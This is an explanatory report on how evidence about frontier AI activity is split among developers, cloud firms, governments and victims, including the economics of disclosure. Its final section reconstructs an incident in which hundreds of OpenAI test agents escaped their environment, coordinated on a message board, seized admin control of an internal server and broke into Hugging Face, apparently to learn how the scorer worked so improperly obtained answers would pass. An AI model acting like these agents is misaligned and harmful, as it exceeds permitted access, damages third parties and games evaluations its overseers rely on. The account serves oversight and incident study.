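# Fragmented monitoring and information sharing for frontier AI activity

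## What frontier AI activity is and who can observe it

Frontier AI commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, program, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas earlier systems usually did one job. The companies that train such models, known as developers, include Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Frontier AI also includes models that developers never release outside the company.

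Governments, researchers and ordinary users want to know what frontier AI models can do, who is running them and what has gone wrong. Much of the evidence exists, but no single party holds all of it. A developer has logs and test results, and the company that rents it computers has bills and power readings. An intelligence agency may know something that neither of them does. If an AI agent (a model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself) breaks into a business's network, that business has its own server records. Some of these parties could not recognise the importance of their records on their own.

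### The stages of frontier AI activity

Training or running an AI model takes compute, which is computing work measured in arithmetic operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first phase of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators took an interest in compute: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, states can restrict the supply of advanced chips, and rules can set thresholds in numbers of operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

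A developer first buys chips or rents them from a cloud firm. It then trains a model on very large amounts of data and refines it for particular kinds of work, testing as it goes. The developer may next use the model in its own work, which is called internal deployment. At release, outsiders get access through an online service or by downloading the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Much of the public use that follows happens inside products that other companies have built on the model.

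Outsiders know least about internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. An internally deployed system does real work, such as writing the company's code or analysing experiments for the next model. It may also differ substantially from the product that customers later see. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and an internal system can have permissions that no customer would get, such as the ability to launch training runs. Outsiders can learn about a released system from user reports, press coverage and rivals' scrutiny, whether or not the developer cooperates, but they have no such sources for internal use.

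In practice, the sequence is less orderly. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts daily through February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, and there may have been no single day when it went from experiment to tool. Training compute has also become a weaker guide to what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra compute during use. An observer who counts only the computing operations in the main run will therefore miss part of the gain.

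### Who sees what

Developers see the most of frontier AI activity, and see it earliest. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that before a frontier training run begins, the company already knows the planned dates, the compute it expects to use, the contents of the dataset and the location of the machines. It should also have a forecast of how capable the model will be. Once training starts, it can watch progress as it happens. But a developer cannot observe what happens inside rival companies, or how people use copies of its model that they have downloaded and run on their own hardware. Sometimes another firm hosts the model, as Microsoft has done for the French developer Mistral. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, say that in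 such arrangements the host and the maker of the application hold the usage data.

Cloud firms know how much computing a customer does but very little about what it is for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) sorts their records by type. Cloud firms hold names, payment details and internet addresses, many of which a determined customer could fake. They also have billing records, which the customer can hardly alter, showing which chips the customer used and for how many hours. They measure power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep the service running. Cloud services are typically designed so that the firm cannot inspect a customer's code or training data. A cloud firm can therefore tell that a customer had the means for a frontier training run, but not what any resulting model can do. Its records also cover only its own machines. Ansari notes that they miss computers that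 a developer owns and do not add up the usage of a customer who spreads work over several providers.

Chip makers have sales records but see much less after the sale. NVIDIA says its AI chips contain no hardware tracking technology. The monitoring software it has announced is optional, and customers install it and control the data. Export rules can provide a little more information. Under a US rule in force since November 19, 2026, regulators expect exporters to keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

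Governments differ in what they can see. They may have export licences, intelligence and the incident notices that some laws require, and a few test models themselves. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the government asks participating developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the tests, which measure hacking ability against a classified threshold. Outsiders can see little of this arrangement. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the testing framework it completed in August.

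Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before deployment, but under voluntary agreements with developers, so its access depends on others' goodwill. The minister responsible says in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026) that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Governments learn about internal deployment mostly from what developers report. Statutes in California and New York call for quarterly risk summaries but not the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either statute for checking the summaries. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that governments and their suppliers also have little incentive to disclose governments' own use of AI for sensitive work.

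Third-party evaluators, who test models or review a developer's safety evidence, see only what the developer allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that they often lack the access they need to assess risk, and warns that information available from outside can mislead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside developers continuously, with the same access as staff who do comparable jobs. Evaluators who visit only before a release do not have this access to what happens between visits.

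A business that builds a product on a frontier model can record what its users asked and how the product answered. People affected by the product often see only the outcome. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of recruiters who screen CVs with AI, where a rejected applicant may never learn that a model was involved. Similarly, a company that suffers an intrusion may notice the harm before anyone else but have no way to trace it to a model.

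The public relies on announcements, journalism and whatever developers and evaluators choose to publish. Until recently governments had little more information, and Belfield recalls that states first heard of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. Very large data centers are harder to hide because satellites can detect their gas turbines or their connections to a power plant. But Ansari points out that observers cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone.

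| Party | Buying chips | Training | Testing | Internal deployment | Release | Public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own orders and rentals | Plans in advance, then live logs | Its own full results | Whatever it chooses to log | Its plans and safety evidence | Use of its own service; little on downloaded copies |
| Cloud firm | Which customers rent which chips | Chip-hours, power, network traffic; no code or data | Chip-hours, not results | Chip-hours, not purpose | Models it hosts | Volume on its servers; content usually private |
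| Chip maker | Sales | Nothing, unless the customer opts in | Nothing | Nothing, unless the customer opts in | Public information | Nothing, unless the customer opts in |
| Government | Export licences, intelligence | Developers' notices, intelligence | Its own tests, where it has access | Summaries, incident notices, tips from staff | Developers' documents; early access in some countries | Incident notices, surveys |
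| Third-party evaluator | Public information | Only by agreement | Its own tests, within the access it has | Only by agreement | Its own findings | Tests of the released product |
| Downstream businesses and victims | Public information | Public information | Published results | Nothing, unless the system reaches their network | Product documents | Their own logs and losses |
| Public | Press and company statements | Satellite images of large sites | Published results | Leaks and whistleblowers | Announcements | Personal experience, press, incident databases |

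### Monitoring, verification and the exchange of information

Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about what AI systems and their developers are doing. Verification means checking a party's claim, or its compliance with a rule, against evidence that the party does not fully control. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives the example of a developer that declares it used its compute to train several small models and not one large one, which would have fallen under stricter rules. A cloud firm that files the usage records is monitoring the developer, and it begins verifying when it compares those records with the declaration. Little verification happens at present. Ansari, writing in April 2026, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

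The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three further terms for what people do with information once they have it. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper describes information sharing as the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange is usually voluntary and runs in several directions, and its purpose is to learn about a danger before anyone is harmed. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a defined kind of event has happened. It is due within a set time after the event and runs one way, typically from company to government, so that the authority can exercise oversight.

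Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it. The affected developer's staff usually lead the response in real time and call in outside specialists or government agencies if needed. Responders often have to act before they understand what happened. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends a plan for containing the system in the meantime.

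The Frontier Model Forum runs an information-sharing channel and, as it told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST on May 14, 2026, takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its case for keeping sharing and mandatory reporting apart is partly practical. If telling rivals about a weakness created a duty to report it, companies would tell them less, which seems right. The Forum also holds that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) better than mandatory reporting does, because broad legal triggers would bury serious reports under trivial ones. This second claim calls for some caution because the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report. Stein and colleagues observe that voluntary cooperation depends on goodwill and can skew which companies supply the most information. A regulator who relied on it for near misses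 would know most about the most forthcoming developers, who may not be the ones having the near misses.

### Missing, withheld and disputed information

Suppose that a developer uses an unreleased agent to maintain its internal software. The agent finds an old password and uses it to copy files from a payroll company's server. The developer's log lists every command the agent ran, but not the agent's written reasoning, because an engineer had turned off that recording to save storage. A week later, the developer reads the log, decides that the agent copied only a folder of test data, and tells nobody. The payroll company has found a login it cannot explain and believes that a thief took 40,000 salary records.

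The agent's reasoning is missing because nobody recorded it, so it cannot be obtained by court order. The developer has the list of commands but has withheld it. The extent of the copying is disputed because both companies have relevant records and have drawn different conclusions.

Each problem needs its own remedy. Stein and Dunlop distinguish the first two when they explain why so little is known about AI after release. Some information has no standard collection process, so even the companies have only part of it, while other information is held by companies that do not share it. A disclosure law helps with the second problem but not the first, which requires someone to decide in advance what to log and to pay for it. Withholding information is not always misconduct, because a log may contain customers' private data or details that would help an attacker.

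Further evidence, ideally from someone with no stake in the answer, can settle some disputes. In the payroll case, the cloud firm's traffic figures might do this if they showed that too little data reached the developer's machines that night to contain 40,000 records. No amount of data would settle other disputes. Kwon and Casper note that developers largely decide for themselves which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment. A developer and a regulator could agree on every line of a log and still disagree about whether the regulator should have been told about any of it.

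An outsider cannot distinguish missing information from withheld information. The payroll company has heard nothing, so it cannot tell whether the developer has no log, has one and is withholding it, or had nothing to do with the login. Even a regulator with the legal power to demand the log would need somebody to tell it which company to ask.

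## Why information stays with the party that holds it

Developers don't share some records because nobody has read them. If an AI service handled 100 million conversations a day and a person needed one minute to check each one, checking them all would take more than 200,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A developer will instead read a sample or have software pick out suspicious conversations, and either method can miss an incident that nobody thought to look for. The developer then holds evidence of a problem it doesn't know about.

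Sending all the information to a government would only shift the work of reading it to that government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents. Even public material takes work to gather. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how two researchers for the non-profit Partnership on AI went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to find out what 13 developers had published about the effects of their models.

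### Secrets, lawsuits and expertise

A developer's training methods, data sources and computing budget could help a rival build a similar model. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, that a firm gladly announces an advantage only it can use, because the news discourages competitors. If competitors could profit from the news too, the firm has a reason to keep quiet. A developer that finds a cheap training method therefore has a reason not to disclose it if any well-funded company could copy it. Antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other, can make developers more cautious.

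Fear of lawsuits also keeps people from sharing information, since a written record of a danger can become evidence in court. In the United States, lawsuits revealed what tobacco companies had known about smoking, and Bommasani and colleagues put the payments under the resulting 1998 settlement at $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. AI developers have already faced large claims over training data, including a copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

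*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues instead that developers who document how they manage risks can both become safer and save money. Bommasani and colleagues similarly expect companies with sound, independently checked practices to face fewer lawsuits. These benefits are plausible for a careful company, but one whose files show that it knew of a danger and released the model anyway has little reason to expect them.

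Secrecy rules restrict governments as well. An intelligence agency that learns from an informant that hackers are using a certain model may be unable to warn the developer without exposing the informant. A developer may also hesitate to send sensitive test results to a department that cannot protect them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information security among the qualities a government recipient needs, along with technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act.

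Technical competence matters because a person can receive information and still learn nothing from it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who wants to explain a contribution to ulcer research to a patient, who might need four years of medical school to understand it. Officials without AI expertise can be in the patient's position, and they may also not know what information to request. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address general-purpose models.

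### Control over what is studied and acknowledged

Companies can also manage information to keep awkward facts from becoming a problem for them. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) sorts these practices into four categories, drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries.

A company can influence which research takes place and how it is done. Bommasani and colleagues report that some AI developers' terms of service prohibit safety research, so outsiders who find flaws risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work, known as a safe harbor.

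A company can control who sees the results, inside and outside the firm (information visibility). An engineer warned a secret task force of the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry body, that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down climate risks.

The remaining categories concern how people interpret the evidence. A company can influence which evidence people trust (perceived credibility), as tobacco firms did by paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. A company can also avoid recognising a risk (information acknowledgment), as an AI developer might by treating a significant change to a model as immaterial.

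This history shows that companies with a profitable product and private knowledge of its dangers have sometimes hidden those dangers for decades. It cannot show how often AI developers do so, and Bommasani and colleagues explicitly decline to attribute the oil and tobacco companies' motives to AI companies. The restrictions on outside researchers are stronger evidence because they come from the AI industry.

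In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues use these cases to argue for more disclosure. They reason that developers know the most about their models' risks, and that a government needs this knowledge to buy AI products sensibly, write suitable rules and decide where to enforce them. They also expect that publishing this information would make companies compete on safety, because customers and critics could see which ones were neglecting it.

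The paper's tobacco case only partly supports this argument. Outside scientists had strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, yet the first US warning label came in 1966 and said only that smoking "may be hazardous". The public lacked the companies' internal research and also a way to decide whom to believe. The paper therefore calls for independent checks on what companies publish.

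### Why silence does not give firms away

According to one economic argument, companies should not be able to hide bad news for long, because outsiders can treat silence as bad news. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each made this argument. Grossman imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100. The seller knows the number and may leave it off the label, but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with a blank label is empty.

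Suppose firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its score, can prove it at no cost and wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible. If outsiders rate a silent firm at the average, 50, every firm above 50 can raise its rating by publishing its score. Only firms between 0 and 50 then stay silent, so outsiders lower their rating of silent firms to 25. Firms above 25 then publish, the rating drops to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues down to 0.

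Let T be the score below which firms stay silent. A firm scoring exactly T must do equally well by publishing, which earns it a rating of T, or by staying silent, which earns it the average score of the silent firms, T/2. The only solution to T = T/2 is 0, so every firm scoring above 0 publishes. If the world worked like this, a government would need to punish lies but would not need to require disclosure.

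Milgrom's version requires that communication costs nothing and that the audience can detect when someone is withholding information. The second condition fails if some firms have no evidence to publish, because a firm with a bad score can then pass for one with no score. Economists associate this possibility with Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985).

Smith's notes give the formula. Let p be the chance that a firm has no evidence. The silent firms are now a mixture of those without evidence, whose average quality is 50, and those hiding a score below T, whose average is T/2. The firm at T must again do equally well by publishing or staying silent:

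T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)]

For this even spread of scores, the solution is T = 100√p ÷ (1 + √p).

| Chance that a firm has no evidence | Firms with evidence stay silent below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 20% | 31 |
| 50% | 41 |

In the last row, 50 of 100 firms have nothing to publish and about 21 are hiding poor scores. Outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart, so they rate all 71 firms at about 41. The firms hiding scores average only 21 and so look better than they are, while the firms without evidence average 50 and look worse than they are. Even when only one firm in a hundred lacks evidence, as in the second row, the worst firms can still hide their scores.

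Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google published safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in 2025, and that in the meantime outsiders could not tell whether the company had done any safety testing. Unclear tests also make it easier to withhold bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so buyers confuse the bad results with inconclusive ones. AI tests are often hard to interpret. One independent analyst quoted by Transformer could not tell from OpenAI's published tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's own definition of "high risk" for biological weapons, and was unsure whether OpenAI could tell.

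Unraveling also stops early if firms lose something by disclosing. Suppose that every firm knows its score but loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing it, through staff time, lost secrets or legal exposure. A firm at the threshold score T gets T − 10 by publishing and T/2 by staying silent. These are equal when T is 20, so firms below 20 stay silent. If the loss were 50 points or more, nobody would publish. Smith admits that economists often criticise this model for assuming the same loss for every firm. In AI the loss probably varies widely, and a developer with an unusually good safeguard might lose the most by explaining it.

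Smith suggests that when a firm clearly has information but does not share it, the more likely explanation is that it sees a disadvantage in sharing. A developer knows how much compute it used, so if it does not publish the figure, it must see some disadvantage in doing so. If it does not report what its agents did inside the company, the reason is less clear, because it may never have checked. A promise of confidentiality could make the developer more willing to share the compute figure, but would not provide information about its agents that it never collected.

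This assumes that outsiders can verify what a firm publishes. If they cannot, a firm with a score of 5 can claim 95. Outsiders would then have to ignore every claim and rate every firm at 50, and a safe firm could not prove that it was safe. Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A car buyer cannot inspect how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so a maker who promises to pay for breakdowns shows confidence in the car. A developer could similarly promise to pay for harm, but victims could collect only if they could trace the harm to its model, which the victim in the payroll example could not do.

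People may also be too trusting of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. That player earned more when the other player, the guesser, guessed high, while the guesser earned more for accuracy. In theory, silence should have meant the number was 1. Over 45 rounds, most guessers consistently guessed higher than 1 when the other player was silent, so players with middling numbers could profit by staying silent.

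When the researchers told guessers how often players with each number had reported it, the guesses improved and players reported more often. Experienced regulators might be more suspicious than the people in the experiment, but ordinary customers probably would not be.

*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives another reason for silence, which is uncertainty about what the audience wants to hear. A developer may not know whether a test result counts as good news, because the same report of a model's excellent hacking ability might impress a military customer and alarm a regulator.

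### How much developers publish

Developers fall well short of full disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 40, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney at 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Most published tests of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not rule out that a model had seen some of the answers.

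The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but changes in method make the scores hard to compare across years. The 2024 rise came largely from a new procedure under which companies submitted their own reports and added information to them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the questions for 2025 and raised the standard for several of them. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Still, some of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

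Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low rank but gain little from a high one. The scores fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it. The companies at the top sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. IBM's high score therefore shows that a company can disclose a great deal, but not that OpenAI could do so at the same cost.

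The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether they choose fairly what to disclose. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) studied more than 7,800 AI-related filings that companies made to the US financial regulator to announce important events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. Some of these companies may have had only good news, and most were not frontier developers. But investors who relied on such filings would hear much more about AI's benefits than its failures.

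### The case for confidentiality

Disclosing more information can sometimes cause harm. A detailed account of how someone bypassed a model's safeguards also shows others how to do it, and Bommasani and colleagues note that such methods often work on other companies' models too. One developer's disclosure can therefore endanger another's customers. Computer security researchers usually handle this problem by warning those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Chatbot conversations can also be private, and a developer that published them to support a claim about safety would harm its users.

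Kolt and colleagues propose giving different parties different information. Governments would receive everything, including plans for upcoming training runs. Selected independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, and so would other developers, but only if they contributed their own. This protects trade secrets from rivals, though safeguards and trade secrets can overlap. For example, a new way to make a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

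Bommasani and colleagues think that companies could publish much more before facing hard choices of this kind. Rivals often know a fact already, and general descriptions of a risk seldom help an attacker. Companies have disclosed some figures and later stopped disclosing them, which gives this view some support, although they may have stopped because they found that disclosure hurt them.

The most awkward objection to a duty to disclose is that it can discourage companies from looking for problems. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that sellers may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can demand it later. In the earlier market where half of the firms have no evidence, a firm that runs tests can publish a good score and hide a bad one. Its expected rating is then about 59, compared with 41 if it has nothing to show.

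Now suppose a law makes firms publish every result they have. A firm that publishes nothing must then have no results, so outsiders rate it at 50. A firm that runs tests also expects an average rating of 50, because it can no longer hide a bad score. If tests cost money, the firm has no reputational reason to run them.

A disclosure law would not end testing, because developers have other reasons to test, such as finding faults before customers do. But it could discourage the searches most likely to turn up something alarming. Two of the policies Ezell and Bucknall discuss are relevant to this problem. A government could require the tests themselves, but that works only for dangers officials already know about. Or it could expand legal privileges, which keep certain documents out of court, so that a company could investigate its own failures more freely. However, if a privilege covered the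 developer's investigation in the payroll case, the payroll company might never be able to use that investigation in court.

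## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was reconstructed from several parties' records

Something close to the payroll example happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not who was behind it. OpenAI had detailed records of its agents' actions but did not know that they had broken into another company. Neither company connected the break-in to OpenAI's test until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended.

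### Two separate investigations

Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on July 13 and announced the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents and described a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's staff knew how the agents had got in and that they had taken several credentials (passwords and digital keys). The staff did not know which model the agents ran on, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download. The main model was in fact one that OpenAI had never released.

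Hugging Face's staff first gave the log to commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They say the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

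OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data. That date comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

By then, OpenAI staff had been seeing signs of trouble for almost two months. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages on a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission. The service was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines to store software packages. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need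 to stop.

The agents' traffic then overloaded Artifactory, and on July 5 responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, told JFrog about the flaw the next day and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. Information was therefore fragmented within OpenAI as well as between companies. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

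### The match on July 20

On July 19, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about unusual account activity in the company's research systems. Nobody yet had reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found that the agents had been keeping files in an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face.

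Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. The two companies had been investigating the same event.

Any one of these matches could have had another explanation. Two intruders could have stolen the same password, and the server name could have meant that OpenAI was a second victim whose machines the intruder was passing through. Together, the matches made coincidence very unlikely. But OpenAI found them while trying to get some passwords cancelled, not while checking whether its own agents were the intruder. If the agents had left no Hugging Face credentials in that account, the two investigations might have stayed separate for much longer.

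OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible for the intrusion. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that Hugging Face had learned of OpenAI's responsibility only that week. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted on July 24 that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack.

### What each party could see

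METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, joined the inquiry at the end of July. They examined the agents' behaviour using records that OpenAI supplied and published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| Party | What it had | What it lacked |
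|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs of its own platform; some of the agents' logs from an outside machine | The identity of the agents' operator; the agents' reasoning |
| OpenAI | The agents' commands and written reasoning; logs of its own systems | Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials |
| JFrog | Expert knowledge of Artifactory | Any view of OpenAI's privately run copy until OpenAI reported the flaws |
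| Modal, a cloud company | Knowledge of whether its own platform was intact | The purpose of the activity in a customer's application |
| Organization 1 | The account where the agents kept files | The knowledge that OpenAI's agents were using it |
| METR and Redwood | Transcripts and messages from OpenAI; interviews with its researchers | Direct access to either company's systems |

Hugging Face's fuller account, published on July 27 and quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), combined some of the agents' logs with logs from Hugging Face's own platform. The agents' base for the attack was an application run by one of Modal's customers, and Hugging Face's staff recovered the logs from it while shutting the agents out. By matching the two sets of logs, the staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

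The accounts also start at different points because they draw on different evidence. OpenAI's account of the intrusion begins on July 8, inside its own systems. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins in the early hours of July 9. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached the Modal customer's application that morning, so Hugging Face's account starts at about the time the agents arrived at the machine that supplied its logs.

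The infrastructure companies, JFrog and Modal, each held a small but necessary part of the information, and neither was well placed to discover the whole incident alone. JFrog could reproduce the flaws in Artifactory and check the repairs, but only after OpenAI described the flaws. Modal could confirm that nobody had compromised its platform.

### Corrections to the first accounts

Hugging Face inferred from the logs that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their hacking test. This inference was sensible, since the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. OpenAI held the agents' written reasoning, which pointed to a different motive. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained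 improperly.

The outside investigation also found that the attack was larger than it had appeared. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 figure with the earlier belief that one or two agents were involved. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had also expected something much smaller. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra recalls suspecting that press reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other were garbled.

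Other corrections came from the companies. OpenAI first described the main model as a "pre-release" model, which suggested a future product. On July 28 it called the model an internal-only prototype, and it now says it never intended to release it. The same update named Artifactory, which Hugging Face had not identified, and disclosed that the agents had broken into four accounts on four services. Modal had meanwhile confirmed that the agents had used its service. Forlini reported that Hugging Face then edited its account to clarify that the weak point was the customer's application and that Modal itself was unharmed.

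Some details in the accounts still don't fully match. OpenAI says that on July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Both may be right if the others did not work or the two reports counted differently. The investigators could not resolve such differences before publication because they had not seen OpenAI's report and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

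### The terms of the outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They agreed with the company on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
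4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, how good its own investigation was, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

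OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It says it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Nearly all the records the investigators read were from July 7 onwards. They could not examine the warnings in May, or the days up to July 19 when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. What the public knows about those periods comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company has disclosed some embarrassing facts about them, including the decision in June to let the test continue, but nobody outside the company has checked whether there are others.

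OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts from those dates, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and sometimes got it.

The investigators had no access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model under altered conditions, for example with a solvable task, to see whether it would still have cheated. They had to infer its motives from what it wrote and did at the time.

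OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators wanted to quote more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some numbers, details of how it trained the main model, and parts of the investigators' methods, citing intellectual property.

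In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they had been unable to describe. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions beyond what the text notes. Readers have to trust their judgment of what matters, but the statement would have made it harder for OpenAI to delete a major finding unnoticed.

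### The first transcripts and the later set

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for them. It had picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the weaknesses the agents had used. The investigators did not know how many relevant transcripts this search had missed. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

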